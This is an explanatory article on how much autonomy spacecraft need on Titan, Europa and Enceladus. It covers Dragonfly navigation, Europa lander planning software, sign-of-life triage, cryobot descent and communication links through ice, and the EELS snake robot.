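A drone successfully retraced its path over real sand, though one of the four landings missed by more than the 10-meter radius of a safe site. The drone had disadvantages that Dragonfly won't have. Its laser measured only one distance, so the software assumed the ground was flat, which worsened image matches over dune crests. Witte and colleagues also found that the camera pointed about 1.4 degrees away from where the software assumed. This error barely showed on the way out because successive pictures shared it, but it became obvious on the way back, when the drone faced the other way.

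Dragonfly's most complete rehearsal so far took place in a laboratory. NASA (2026) announced on October 23 that the craft had completed its first simulated flight, from separation to landing. According to OKDiario's *Así es el primer vuelo del dron Dragonfly de la NASA*, the software ran in real time on electronics like those that will fly, and received simulated data from the cameras, lidar and inertial units. Graphics processors drew each camera view in 20 to 70 milliseconds, the same time the real cameras will take to expose a picture. The lidar was the last piece engineers needed to simulate the whole flight, after earlier tests of a single rotor, a short hop and part of a scout flight.

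The test shows that the parts work together and that the computers run fast enough. It reveals less about Titan, because the engineers who wrote the navigation software also had to invent the terrain. NASA did not publish the length, height or duration of the simulated flight.

The team next plans to repeat the flight on Dragonfly itself, using its actual electronics. It will also simulate other kinds of flight and introduce faults on purpose, which would test the choice between continuing, returning and landing. NASA has given no dates for these tests. Engineers at Lockheed Martin are testing the mechanism that lowers Dragonfly out of its shell, tilting it to imitate swinging under a parachute. Universe Today's *NASA's Dragonfly Rotorcraft Begins Integration and Testing Ahead of Mission To Titan* reported that the company would take over for tests of the whole system in early 2027, before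 final checks at APL late that year.

No laboratory can reproduce Titan's cold, dense air and weak gravity at once. Michael Wright, who leads the work on entry and descent, told Aerospace America that testing is like a jigsaw puzzle, with engineers matching the conditions they can and combining the results in a simulation.

### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's 1.8 kg helicopter Ingenuity, the only aircraft that has flown on another planet under its own power, had trouble with sand. It travelled to Mars with Perseverance and first flew on April 19, 2021. NASA had planned up to five flights, but Ingenuity made 72 and covered about 17 km. People sent it a plan for each flight, and its software did the flying.

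Like Dragonfly, Ingenuity tracked its motion with inertial sensors, a laser altimeter and a downward-facing camera. On its sixth flight, one picture went missing and every later one carried the wrong timestamp. The software kept correcting for errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees. It landed safely, partly because its designers had made it ignore the camera just before touchdown.

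On January 18, 2024, Ingenuity rose 12 meters above smooth sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, its software could no longer find enough features to track. NASA's engineers concluded that it had probably come down with too much sideways speed and hit the slope of a ripple. The sudden tilt overloaded and broke all four rotor blades, and Ingenuity never flew again.

Dragonfly will start its work in a field of dunes, which makes the comparison with Ingenuity uncomfortable, but differences between the two vehicles should help. Ingenuity tracked individual points, such as pebbles, whereas Dragonfly compares whole pictures, so it can use faint patterns spread across the sand. Its lidar uses its own laser light, so it can measure slopes even where the camera detects nothing.

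Dragonfly can also fly longer than Ingenuity without its camera. Ingenuity used inexpensive inertial sensors of a kind found in phones. An accelerometer error of 4 thousandths of Earth's gravity adds 1.2 meters per second of false speed in 30 seconds. The error assumed for Dragonfly is a hundred times smaller and adds about 1 centimeter per second in the same time.

Errors in the estimated tilt matter more for Dragonfly. If the software's estimate were off by a constant 0.2 degrees, the position error would be less than 9 meters after one minute without a usable picture, but about 850 meters after ten. That is more than the width of ground the camera can see from 400 meters up, so Dragonfly might fail to find its breadcrumbs. At 10 meters per second, Dragonfly would have to cross 6 km of featureless sand to go ten minutes without a usable picture, and a few hundred meters should do no harm.

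Nobody knows how featureless the sand is, because Huygens landed among rounded stones and Cassini's radar could not show ripples. In the California tests, a flight at dusk over featureless ground hinted at the problem. The sand was so dim that a faint pattern from the camera competed with it, and the software rejected several matches. Those matches became usable when engineers later subtracted the pattern from the pictures. Making the software stricter about false matches also makes it reject more true ones, so it runs out of usable matches sooner.

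### What people decide between flights

People will choose where Dragonfly goes, which sites it scouts, whether it lands at one of them and what it does on the ground. NASA says pictures from two downward-facing cameras will help the mission team judge whether a spot is safe for the drill and the seismometer. Dragonfly can wait for these decisions because it stands still on the ground and its generator keeps working.

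Earth stays above Dragonfly's horizon for about eight Earth days. Then comes a night of the same length, when Dragonfly hibernates and charges its battery. Sending a question and getting the answer takes two to three hours. If the mission team needs one Earth day for each decision, it can make about eight before nightfall.

The team can also reduce the risk over sand, but only after the first flight. Dragonfly will store camera pictures and lidar maps during that flight and send them after landing. These will show how much texture the dunes have. If long stretches look smooth, the team can make later flights shorter or route them over the ground between the dunes.

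## What would a lander on Europa or Enceladus have to decide alone?

NASA's proposed Europa lander would run on a battery that could not be recharged. It would dig at least 10 cm into the ice, below the layer that radiation has sterilized, and analyze samples for signs of life. To finish before its energy ran out, its software would choose some of the places to dig and most of the data to send home. Dragonfly can wait for instructions on Titan because its generator keeps charging its battery, and a nuclear-powered lander on Saturn's moon Enceladus would also have much more time to get instructions from Earth.

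### Thirty days on one battery

*Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, by Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, describes the conditions a lander would face on Europa. A signal takes about 45 minutes to reach Earth, and Earth is out of the lander's sight for 42 of every 84 hours. The battery and Jupiter's radiation limit the mission to about 30 days. Nobody has seen Europa's surface at the scale of a lander's arm. Europa Clipper should reach Jupiter in 2030, but it probably won't show enough detail to plan the lander's digging.

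For the version of the lander without a relay orbiter, JPL set a target of 50 kWh from a battery of about 100 kg. According to Brandon, Seong and colleagues (2022), in *Development of High Specific Energy Li/CFx Primary Battery Cells for Deep Space Missions*, the lander would draw about 20 watts asleep and up to 500 watts while sampling. Sleeping through one blackout would therefore use

20 W × 42 h = 840 Wh

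which is 1.7 percent of 50 kWh. The same energy would run the lander at its peak power for an hour and 40 minutes.

A blackout would actually use a somewhat larger share of the energy, because engineers can't count on the whole 50 kWh. They initially set aside about 45 percent for safety margins, aging in storage and radiation damage, so one blackout would use 3.1 percent of what remained. Tests later suggested that setting aside 16 percent might be enough, which would lower the blackout's share to 2 percent.

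Better cells also help. The lithium cells that JPL developed with the manufacturer EaglePicher store 695 watt-hours per kilogram, while the previously flown cells in JPL's comparison store about 420. In a battery of 1,248 cells, the improvement over the original design adds 7.7 kWh, enough for the lander to sleep through nine blackouts, about as many as a 30-day mission would have. NASA (2023) credits this work with giving the lander enough energy, in theory, to meet its main science goals.

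Waiting for instructions from Earth would strain the lander's schedule more than its energy supply. Under the mission plan, the lander chooses a site and digs a trench there during its first Europan day, which lasts about three and a half Earth days. Wagner and colleagues say this leaves time for only one round of consultation with Earth before the trench is finished. The team that operated Phoenix, a lander that dug into Martian ice in 2008, could go through several rounds to compare possible sites.

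### What people would keep for themselves

JPL wrote a reference mission to test how the lander might divide decisions with people on Earth. The lander would always manage its seismometer, panoramas and communication schedule by itself. During the first three rounds of digging and sampling, it would stop after each step and wait for people to approve the next. If they were satisfied with its choices, they could remove the stops.

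Even then, the lander could sample only while Earth was in view, so that people could step in quickly. During a blackout, it would record quakes and take pictures. Letting it make sampling decisions itself would therefore save time mainly during the 42 hours of contact, when each question takes at least an hour and a half to answer. If a sample needed five approvals and each took four hours, the waiting would use up almost half of a contact period.

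The lander would also choose samples by rules that people had set. It would rank the sites from pictures, but people could change the order or send it a different plan. It could take up to three samples from one site, and if a sample showed no sign of life, it would move on to the next-best site. If its arm broke, it would wait for instructions from Earth.

### How the planner builds a schedule

JPL tried two programs in this role. TRACE follows a flowchart that people draw in advance, with branches for failures and discoveries. MEXEC uses search to build its own schedule. Russino, Wang and colleagues explain how the search works in *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission*.

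People first break each goal into smaller tasks. To sample a site, the lander must dig a trench, collect ice, carry it to the instruments, analyze it and send the results. The lander can sometimes reach the same goal in several ways. For example, it can skip the digging if it already has a trench, and it can send either full or compressed data.

Each way of reaching a goal has a predicted energy use and a utility, a number for how much the result is worth. The utility counts only when the data reaches Earth. The planner also has an expected duration and required conditions for each task.

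Suppose the lander has 5 kWh left and can do each of the following once. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Energy | Value | Value per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig a new trench, analyze a sample, send full data | 4 kWh | 10 | 2.5 |
| Sample the existing trench, send compressed data | 2 kWh | 7 | 3.5 |
| Record quakes, take a panorama, send both | 0.5 kWh | 1 | 2 |

The planner begins with an empty plan and decides which addition to examine next by calculating

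priority = value of the plan so far + (value of the addition / its energy)

The planner starts with the existing trench, which offers the most value per kilowatt-hour, then adds the quakes and panorama for a total value of 8. The remaining energy is too little for a new trench, so it drops that combination. It goes back and starts with the new trench instead, then adds the quakes and panorama. This plan has a value of 11 and uses 4.5 kWh, so the planner chooses it. If the computer had had time to examine only two additions, it would have stopped at 8.

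If each plan's value were a single number, a hundred recordings of quiet ground might count for more than one sample. The full prototype therefore keeps a ranked list of scores. It compares two plans by the most important score and uses the next one only to break a tie. A plan with a sample always beats a plan without one, however unlikely that sample is to contain signs of life. Mission designers can refine the order, for instance by ranking the first sample above the seismometer and the seismometer above the second and third samples.

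Wagner and colleagues accept that this ranking may produce less science than a planner that could weigh probabilities would. In return, people can see which objective made the software rank one plan above another.

The predictions improve as the lander works. If the first sample takes twice the expected energy, the planner uses the measured figure for the next sample at that site. Results can also change a task's value. In an earlier version of the planner, described in *Using Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Model Parameter Updates to Address Environmental Uncertainty* (Wang, Russino and colleagues, 2020), signs of life at one spot raised the value of sampling there again. That version replaced the old estimate with the latest one, so a single misleading measurement could have a large effect.

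As on Perseverance, a second part of the software carries out the schedule and can delay a task that isn't ready to start. It can also retry one that has failed. Both responses take little computing. If neither works, the planner searches for a new schedule using the actual time, battery charge and results. The lander contacts Earth for help only if replanning also fails.

### Four ways to handle a failure

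Russino and colleagues simulated a simple mission with one trench, three samples and some recordings of quakes and panoramas. They compared four ways of running it:

- With a fixed plan, the lander stops for good at the first failure.
- With ground repair, it stops at each failure until people on Earth have fixed the problem.
- With flexible execution, it can delay or retry a task before it asks Earth.
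- With replanning, it can also change the schedule before it asks Earth.

In the calculations, each task had a 10 percent chance of failing. Delaying or retrying would solve 30 percent of failures, replanning would solve 60 percent of the rest, and controllers on Earth could solve all the others. Under these assumptions, a lander with a fixed plan completes nine tasks on average before it stops.

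For a plan that relies on ground repair, Wang, Russino and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization*, estimate the value of the mission as

value = *u* × (*b* − *n* × *p* × *c*)

where *u* is the average value earned per unit of energy, *b* is the energy in the battery, *n* is the number of tasks, *p* is the chance that a task fails and *c* is the energy that each call for help costs. Flexible execution and replanning reduce the number of calls.

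The effect on time is easier to picture. Suppose Earth needs eight hours to answer, including the signal's travel. If failures occur at random while Earth is in view, about one answer in five comes too late for that contact and has to wait until the blackout is over. The average wait is then about 15 hours. For a mission of 60 sampling tasks, the assumed failure rates give these totals:

| Approach | Failures that need Earth | Total wait |
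|---|---|---|
| Ground repair | 6 | 3.8 days |
| Flexible execution | 4.2 | 2.7 days |
| Replanning | 1.7 | 1.1 days |

Replanning saves almost three days of a 30-day mission but relatively little energy, because a lander sleeping at 20 watts would use only 1.8 kWh in 3.8 days.

Each approach ran 50 times in each of three scenarios. In the basic scenario, tasks on average used the predicted amount of energy, with random variation of about 10 percent. The fixed plan achieved the least value, ground repair did considerably better, flexible execution did better still, and replanning did best.

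In the other two scenarios, tasks used 10 percent more or less energy than predicted. The value did not change in proportion, because most of it comes in large steps, when the lander sends home the results of a sample. Higher energy use barely affected the value under ground repair but reduced it under replanning, although the planner could still use leftover energy for quakes and panoramas when too little remained for another sample. Lower energy use left enough energy for one more round of sampling under ground repair, and the value under replanning also rose a lot.

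The simulation favored replanning in two ways. Some tasks turned out during the mission to be worth more than expected, and only the replanning approach could take advantage of this. The simulation also assumed that every attempted repair worked, whereas a real planner might misdiagnose a failure and make it worse. The size of the benefit also depends on how much energy a call to Earth uses, which the researchers set in advance. The ranking is plausible, but a mission team can't use the simulation to predict how many extra samples to expect.

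### Twelve simulated missions

Wagner and colleagues tested both programs in a more detailed simulation, with models of the instruments, battery, heaters and radio. A single 30-day mission took more than 24 hours to simulate, so they chose 12 scenarios instead of varying every condition systematically. The table shows some results for TRACE.

| Scenario | Samples collected |
|---|---|
| Every sample shows signs of life | 6 |
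| No sample shows signs of life | 9 |
| Weak battery at the start, sudden loss of charge, or slow radio link | 2–3 |
| More data than expected that must be sent by the end of the mission | 4 |

The lander collected the most samples when it found nothing, because it then had little data to send. In the scenario where every sample showed signs of life, it sent about 7,200 megabits. Transmitting took 48 percent of the energy it used, and listening for commands took another 19 percent. Russino and colleagues had designed their planner assuming that digging and sampling would use the most energy.

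In the simulation, the lander normally sent data at 50 kilobits per second, so 7,200 megabits would take 40 hours. When the rate fell to 5 kilobits per second, the same data would have needed 400 hours, more than all the contact time in 30 days. The lander therefore had to give up samples and still left a lot of data unsent.

The lander also had to decide when to stop all other work and transmit until its battery died. It was to do this once the remaining charge was only just enough to send the data it was due to return. When every sample was positive, it reached this point after 80 percent of the mission, with a third of its charge left.

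TRACE sometimes switched from collecting data to sending it at the wrong time. Because it reacted to events without planning ahead, it might start a task that produced a lot of data just before the switch and then lack the energy to send it. MEXEC once switched too early, sent everything, and went back to collecting data because it had energy left. Nobody had explicitly programmed that response. But the engineers often found it hard to tell why MEXEC had chosen an action, or how changing a value would affect the mission.

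In two scenarios, people on Earth stepped in once, either to change the order of the sites or to replace the plan. The lander collected fewer samples in both. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the wait for instructions and conclude that people should rarely overrule the software. The evidence for this is weak, because Russino and colleagues describe the replacement plan as an order to take only one sample at each site, which would reduce the total even without any delay. The simulation also couldn't show whether people would have chosen better samples.

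Both programs met most but not all of the success criteria. When tasks ran long, the lander could miss a scheduled transmission from Earth. Wagner and colleagues say the tests increased confidence in the software, but not to the level mission controllers want.

### Slow computers

A lander's flight computer would take much longer to plan than the computers engineers use to develop its software. Space processors must withstand radiation and use little power, so they are much slower than ordinary ones. Russino and colleagues put the processor on the Perseverance rover at 200 to 300 million instructions per second, compared with more than 300 billion for a desktop chip from 2016. Perseverance's planner also gets only part of the rover's processing time, so it runs several thousand times slower than it would on a typical laptop. A search that takes one second on the laptop could take an hour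 or more on the rover.

The Europa lander would have a faster computer than Perseverance, but probably still a much slower one than computers on Earth. MEXEC was built for slow computers, so it examines a limited number of plans and schedules the most important tasks first, then fits the others around them. Wagner and colleagues did not limit the whole prototype to a spacecraft's computing power, so its performance in simulation doesn't prove that it would run fast enough on Europa.

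### Tests with real ice

In August 2022, JPL took a prototype lander to the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. Software examined the ice ahead, chose where to dig and planned the arm's movements. The lander drilled 10 cm down, scooped up 100 grams of ice from below the surface and sent its data to a ground station. TRACE commanded this work and ran in 58 sampling tests on the glacier.

The field test showed that software could link the steps of sampling on natural, uneven ice. It did not test MEXEC's search for the best schedule, because TRACE controlled the test. The glacier was also an easier place to work than Europa. Europa's surface is about 100 kelvins (−173 °C), so its ice may be much harder, and the lander would have to warm its arm before every movement. Gravity there is less than a seventh of Earth's, so a lander that pushed hard on its drill could lift itself off the ground.

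NASA has two testbeds for studying such problems. The Ocean World Lander Autonomy Testbed is a physical lander with an arm and a sampling tool, and it imitates low gravity. OceanWATERS is a simulator that models the terrain, the lander and how the ground responds. Other teams can connect their own planning software, including the Europa prototype, to the simulator. Engineers can repeat a failure many times in the simulator, then use the physical arm to check whether the simulated forces were realistic.

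In 2025, researchers at Caltech and JPL tested the AI Space Cortex, software for landers on icy moons, using a lander's arm in a JPL laboratory. The software was meant to detect problems during sampling and work around them instead of entering safe mode. This addresses a weakness of the planning simulations, which assumed that the lander would recognize each failure correctly.

### Choosing which evidence reaches Earth

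The lander could not send everything it measured, so its software would have to pick out the results that might show life. In the prototype, three instruments examine each sample. One separates and identifies molecules, a microscope looks for cells, and a spectrometer identifies minerals by how they scatter laser light.

The software combines the instruments' results with pictures of the surroundings into nine lines of evidence. These include the amounts and pattern of organic molecules, whether the molecules favor one of two mirror-image forms, and whether the microscope shows anything shaped like a cell. Each line gets a score from 0 to 1. Scores above a threshold, 0.5 in the prototype, count as a yes, and a chart that scientists wrote lists which combinations indicate life. For example, cell-like shapes and suitable minerals are not enough if the molecules show nothing unusual.

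Requiring several instruments to agree reduces false alarms. If three instruments each gave a false alarm for one lifeless sample in ten, all three would do so for only one in a thousand, provided their errors were independent. The errors might not be independent, since microbes carried from Earth could set off false alarms in all three.

The software then decides how urgently to send the data. It sends signs of life as soon as Earth is in view. Data that people need for their next decision goes out at the next scheduled contact, and other important results must reach Earth before the mission ends. The lander sends the rest only if it has energy left, which is unlikely. The software also condenses less interesting results, in extreme cases to a few summary statistics.

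A lander can prepare two versions of the same measurement. In an example by Wagner and colleagues, a molecular analysis that scores 0.75 produces a short version to send at the next contact and a more detailed one to send before the mission ends. People can decide quickly from the short version and check the evidence later.

A false alarm might waste some of the lander's energy, but scientists would have the data to identify it. They might never notice a missed sign of life, because if the software wrongly rated a sample as negative, the lander would leave the site and might send a summary instead of the full measurements. A mission could guard against this by reserving some transmission time for full data from samples the software had rejected.

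People should therefore decide whether the lander has found life. They could test explanations missing from the chart, compare the sample with measurements from laboratories on Earth and argue about the result for years. The software only has to decide, within hours, whether a sample is promising enough to justify sending more data or digging again nearby.

### Two years on Enceladus

The Enceladus Orbilander, another NASA concept, would have less need to decide alone. It would study Enceladus from orbit and then land for about two years, with a nuclear power source to keep it running while people on Earth made decisions. Jets near the moon's south pole throw water from its ocean into space, and some of the ice falls back to the surface, so the lander could collect fresh ocean material without digging deep.

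Signals take longer to reach Earth from Saturn than from Jupiter, but a team that needed two days for each decision could make about 365 decisions in two years on Enceladus, compared with 15 in 30 days on Europa.

A lander might have to use its samples sparingly. Some instruments consume the material they test, so after an inconclusive result the lander would have to choose between using more of the sample and saving it for another instrument. The choice depends on how likely the sample is to contain life, which the lander cannot observe directly.

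A partially observable Markov decision process is a mathematical model for such choices. The software keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, known together as its belief, and updates it after every measurement. It then chooses the action with the best expected result, counting what it might learn for later decisions. For a single yes-or-no question, the update is

new probability = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

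Here *p* is the probability of life before the test, *s* is the chance that the instrument detects life if it is there, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose scientists start with a 1 percent probability that life is present. An instrument that detects life 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time then returns a positive result. The probability rises to 14 percent, which is too low for a claim but high enough to justify another test. If a second, independent instrument with a 70 percent detection rate and a 2 percent false alarm rate also returns a positive result, the probability rises to 85 percent. If the second result is negative, it falls to 5 percent.

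Finding the best action for every possible belief takes a lot of computing. In *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander*, Chien, de la Croix and colleagues (2022) judged methods that do this generally impractical on board. These methods usually assume that actions are instantaneous and happen one at a time, but a lander's tasks take hours and overlap. The Europa lander would also keep revising its model of the surface, so it would have to repeat the calculation.

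A 2025 proposal for the Orbilander avoids much of this difficulty by computing the instrument policy, a rule that gives the best action for each belief, on Earth. The lander would only have to update its belief and look up the action. If the policy divided the probability of life into steps of 1 percent and the remaining sample into ten levels, it would have about 1,000 entries. Tracking which of six instruments had been used would raise that to about 65,000, which even a slow computer could search quickly. People would also have time to inspect the policy before sending it.

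The method depends on accurate error rates. If the first instrument in the example gave false alarms 20 percent of the time instead of 5, the same two positive results would lead to a probability of 59 percent instead of 85. Engineers can measure these rates with samples on Earth, but nobody knows how unfamiliar chemistry in Enceladus's ocean might change them. Because the Orbilander would have two years, scientists could compare the first results with their expectations and send a corrected policy.

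### Where the missions stand

Both NASA missions are still concepts. The survey that sets priorities for American planetary science from 2023 to 2032 ranked the Orbilander second among large new missions, after a Uranus orbiter and probe. It did not prioritize a Europa lander. JPL's work on the lander has nevertheless produced batteries, sampling tools and planning software that other missions could use.

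In 2024, a committee of scientists advising ESA recommended Enceladus as the destination for a future large mission. They favored an orbiter and a lander, which could launch in the early 2040s.

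## How would a probe work beneath an ice shell?

The Europa lander's drill would reach only about 10 cm into the ice, but Europa's ocean probably lies many kilometers down. Engineers propose reaching it with a cryobot, a long, narrow probe that melts or drills its way down from a lander. *Through-Ice Acoustic Communication for Ocean Worlds Exploration* (Lee, Bar-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites 24 km as the most likely thickness of the ice, though it could be from a few kilometers to a few tens of kilometers.

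A cryobot would take years to get through the ice, so people on Earth could make many of its decisions as long as it kept a working link to the surface.

### Melting a way down

A melting probe heats its nose to melt the ice below, then sinks into the meltwater under its own weight. The power it needs grows roughly with the cross-section of the hole, as *VIPER* (2018) explains, so designers make the probe slim. On Europa the heat would come from decaying plutonium or a small reactor.

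The Texas company Stone Aerospace tested a prototype called VALKYRIE on Alaska's Matanuska Glacier in 2014. It was 25 cm wide and 2.5 m long, and a laser on the surface sent it power through a glass fiber. It reached a depth of 30.52 meters at an average of 0.9 meters per hour, according to Stone Aerospace's *VALKYRIE*. At that speed, the descent to Europa's ocean would take

24,000 m ÷ 0.9 m per hour ≈ 26,700 hours ≈ 3 years

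A shell 10 km thick would take 15 months and one of 40 km about five years.

These times are for ice as warm as the glacier's, which was close to its melting point. Melting a kilogram of such ice takes 334 kilojoules, so VALKYRIE needed about 3.8 kW to melt its hole. Melting a kilogram of the 100-kelvin ice near Europa's surface takes about 590 kilojoules.

Cold ice draws heat out through the sides of the probe, and the film of water around the probe has to stay liquid or the probe freezes in place. NASA JPL estimates that a probe can lose 80 to 90 percent of its heat this way near Europa's surface. JPL's cryobot design, PRIME, would produce about 10 kW of heat. If PRIME were as wide as VALKYRIE and had 20 percent of its heat left for melting downwards, it would descend at 0.27 meters per hour and take five months to melt through the first kilometer.

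The ice gets warmer with depth, so the probe speeds up. In ice at 250 kelvins, the same 10 kW would melt through 2.1 meters per hour if no heat escaped sideways. *PRIME* (2022) estimates that the whole descent would take two to six years, depending on the thickness of the shell. A simpler model in *Travel Times of a Descending Melting Probe on Europa* (2024) gives 27 years for a probe kept at 600 kelvins, and longer for a cooler one. Three years is an optimistic estimate until somebody tests a full-size probe in very cold ice.

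The first meters may be the hardest, because heated ice in a vacuum turns to vapor without melting, which can stall the probe. Once the probe is deep enough, the water above it freezes and seals the hole. The probe can then melt ice normally in a closed pocket of water, but it cannot go back up, and anything trailing behind it is frozen into the ice.

### Keeping a link through the ice

A cryobot could unspool an optical fiber behind it or leave relay units in the refreezing hole, each passing signals to the next by radio or sound. Most designs combine a fiber with relays.

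| Link | Range | Data rate | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fiber | the whole descent | far more than the lander can send to Earth | ice shifting along a fault, slow damage over years |
| Radio relays | 1 km between units in an air test | not yet shown in ice | warm, wet or salty ice |
| Acoustic relays | 83 m for data in a glacier, over 10 km predicted | 500 bits per second at 22 m | cracks, bubbles and echoes |
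| No link | none | none | nothing left to break, but the results stay in the probe |

To find out whether a fiber could survive an icequake, Singh, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Surviving in Ocean Worlds*, froze two commercial cables into rows of three ice blocks. In 15 tests at temperatures between 95 and 260 kelvins, they pushed the middle block up to 2.4 cm past its neighbors, sometimes slowly and sometimes in sudden slips. Both cables survived and kept carrying light, as NASA's *Sending Signals Through the Ice on Ocean Worlds* confirms. In warm ice, the cable cut a groove. At about 100 kelvins and the highest speed, the thinner cable's protective jacket broke, but the fiber inside stayed intact.

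Each test lasted less than two hours, but a cable on Europa would have to last for years. Singh and colleagues mention a fiber in a Greenland glacier that failed after about six weeks. Armor helps but adds weight. The thinner cable would weigh 14 kg at a length of 24 km, while the armored one would weigh 86 kg at the same length.

The fiber's data rate would hardly matter, because everything has to pass through the lander's much slower radio.

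Radio relays are meant as a backup. Stone Aerospace is developing units about 30 cm across that use higher frequencies near the surface, where Jupiter's radio noise is strong, and lower ones in the warmer ice below. In 2022 its engineers hung a transmitter 1 km beneath a hot-air balloon to test the low-frequency design. The signal arrived, but at its weakest it had about one twenty-fifth of the predicted power. Stone Aerospace's *PARTI-Pucks* explains only part of the shortfall. The test measured signal strength and sent no data through ice. The next planned trial was through about 500 meters of glacier.

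Close to the ocean, even low-frequency radio may fade, so JPL has tested sending data by sound. On the Matanuska Glacier, Lee and colleagues froze transmitters and receivers into the ice and sent pictures of 40 by 40 pixels. At 22 meters, the pictures arrived at up to 500 bits per second. At 83 meters, echoes caused more errors, and at 124 meters only simple tones got through. The sound had to travel around a curved ice wall full of bubbles, which made the test harsher than a straight path through solid ice.

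Lower-frequency sound travels farther through ice. Lee and colleagues calculate from measurements at the South Pole that a 10-watt sound signal at 1 kilohertz could travel more than 10 km. The lower frequency would probably also reduce the data rate. If the rate fell in proportion to the frequency, it would be about 30 bits per second, and sending the 50-megabit set of images from the first section would take 19 days. Cracks could be a worse problem. When the team stacked loose blocks of ice in the laboratory, no signal got farther than 1.5 meters.

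If the link failed completely, the probe should stop and try its backups, because melting deeper would take it farther from the last working relay. Its heat source lasts for years, so it would have time to do this. This response is simple enough to program before launch.

### Which decisions can wait for Earth

If something happens at the start of a 42-hour lander blackout and people then take eight hours to decide, the decision loop lasts about 52 hours. A probe melting 0.9 meters per hour descends 46 meters in that time. The table uses this speed and the examples explained below to compare the loop with each decision's time to effect.

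| Decision | Time to effect | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Steer around a rock 80 m ahead | about 3 days | Earth |
| Keep the sides from freezing | minutes | the probe |
| Get moving again on top of sediment | no deadline, but 22 m of descent lost per day | Earth, if simple remedies fail |
| Sample a layer 10 cm thick | 7 minutes | the probe |
| Anchor above the ocean | days with warning, seconds without | Earth sets the rule, the probe applies it |
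| Release swimmers | no deadline once the probe is anchored | Earth |
| Turn a swimmer back | minutes to hours | the swimmer |
| Choose what to send | until the memory is full | Earth with a fiber, mostly the probe with sound alone |

VALKYRIE's radar, which the team tested separately on the glacier, could detect a 1-meter-wide object from 80 meters away. The probe would take 89 hours to reach it. In Alaska, VALKYRIE used off-center jets of hot water to turn 7 degrees from vertical. A probe already tilted that far would move 1 meter sideways while descending about 8 meters, which would take nine hours. People would therefore have roughly three days to choose a direction. If a layer of salt were too wide to steer around, they would have to decide whether to melt through it.

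A stall can be urgent or harmless, depending on its cause. Suppose a probe the size of VALKYRIE loses 8 kW through its sides and the heating there fails. A 1 mm film of water would freeze in about a minute and a half, so the software must switch to a spare heater or pump at once.

If the probe has merely come to rest on sediment and its heating still works, it can wait. Wilcox (2017), in *A Deep Subsurface Ice Probe for Europa*, gives a formula for the pocket of water that a steady heat source keeps open in ice at 100 kelvins:

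heat in watts = 4,783 × radius of the pocket in meters

With 10 kW, the melted pocket around the probe would have a radius of 2.1 meters. Very cold ice conducts heat better than the formula assumes, so the true pocket would be smaller, but a probe that delivers its full heat to the ice should not freeze in. If the probe stalls, the software can first try the water jets, which cleared sediment from under VALKYRIE, and then request help from Earth. Even 20 stalls of 52 hours each would add only 43 days to a three-year descent.

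The probe moves slowly, but it can still pass a thin layer of ice before Earth could tell it to take a sample. It passes through a 10 cm layer in seven minutes, while a signal to Earth and back takes an hour and a half. The probe cannot return to ice it has already melted. In 2015, the cryobot VALKYRIE carried an instrument that looked for microbes in the meltwater, and software used the readings to decide when to collect a sample. A probe could instead take samples at fixed depths, which needs no judgment on board but might miss a thin layer.

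At the bottom of the shell, the probe must stop before it falls through. If it fell through and sank at 1 meter per second, it would be 2.7 km down by the time the news reached Earth. Designers have proposed an anchor to hold the probe in the last of the ice. People could choose the distance or temperature at which the probe should use the anchor, and update that choice during the descent. The probe would have to recognize the boundary itself, which salty, slushy ice could make difficult.

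Once the probe is anchored, scientists can study the water for weeks before releasing any robots. NASA JPL's *Cryobot for Ocean Worlds Exploration* describes SWIM, a plan for about four dozen wedge-shaped robots the size of cellphones that would swim away from the probe's heat. If a swimmer's battery lasted two hours, an invented figure, waiting 90 minutes for one answer from Earth would use up three quarters of it. The swimmer would therefore have to decide by itself when to follow a change in the water and when to return within range of the probe.

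### Vehicles under polar ice

Vehicles that explore under Antarctic ice show why a tether is useful. In 2020, operators on Thwaites Glacier lowered the robot Icefin through almost 600 meters of ice and steered it by cable. Ran, a University of Gothenburg vehicle, had no tether and followed programmed routes. In 2022 it traveled as far as 17 km under the Dotson Ice Shelf and brought back maps of the underside. In January 2024 it failed to return from another dive there. Without a link to the vehicle, its team could not help it or learn what had gone wrong.

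JPL's IceNode project plans a fleet of autonomous robots to measure how fast ice shelves melt from below. Wylie's *Autonomous Subsea Robots to Determine Melt-Rate of Ice Shelves* (2024) reports an Arctic test in which engineers lowered a tethered prototype through a hole in the sea ice.

### A snake in a glacier

On Enceladus, a robot might not have to melt through the ice, because the moon's jets rise through natural cracks. JPL built EELS, a snake-like robot driven by rotating screws along its body, to climb down one of these cracks. It would press on both walls to hold itself in place against the rising gas. If it began to slip, it would have seconds to respond.

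In September 2023, JPL took two versions of its EELS robot to the Athabasca Glacier in Canada. *2023 EELS Field Tests at Athabasca Glacier as an Icy Moon Analogue* (Paton, Rieber and colleagues, 2024) describes seven tests of the climbing version in vertical shafts. Safety staff on ropes positioned the robot, which then had to hold its own weight of about 50 kg. In one early test, it climbed 2 cm, slid down a few centimeters, and caught itself before the safety rope took the load. On the second-to-last day, it made a controlled descent of about 1.5 meters while operators watched and adjusted where each screw pressed. On the last day, it descended about the same distance under control, with the software keeping a set force on the walls by itself.

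The crawling version planned its own path about 10 meters down into an ice channel, while people managed its tether. It kept getting stuck on the way back up, so operators took over. On another day it detected a pool and stopped, but operators had to help it find a way around. These distances were short, and people were always ready to step in. The software was better at split-second responses to contact with the ice than at finding a route.

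### How EELS weighs risk

On missions today, engineers judge the risk of a drive before they send the commands. *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before* (Thakker, Paton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the EELS software is meant to do this on board. It uses a risk matrix, a grid that rates each possible failure by likelihood and severity. In one scenario, the front of the robot loses contact with the ground at the edge of a crater. The robot changes to a more stable shape, even though it can then barely move, because being stuck for a while is much less serious than falling in.

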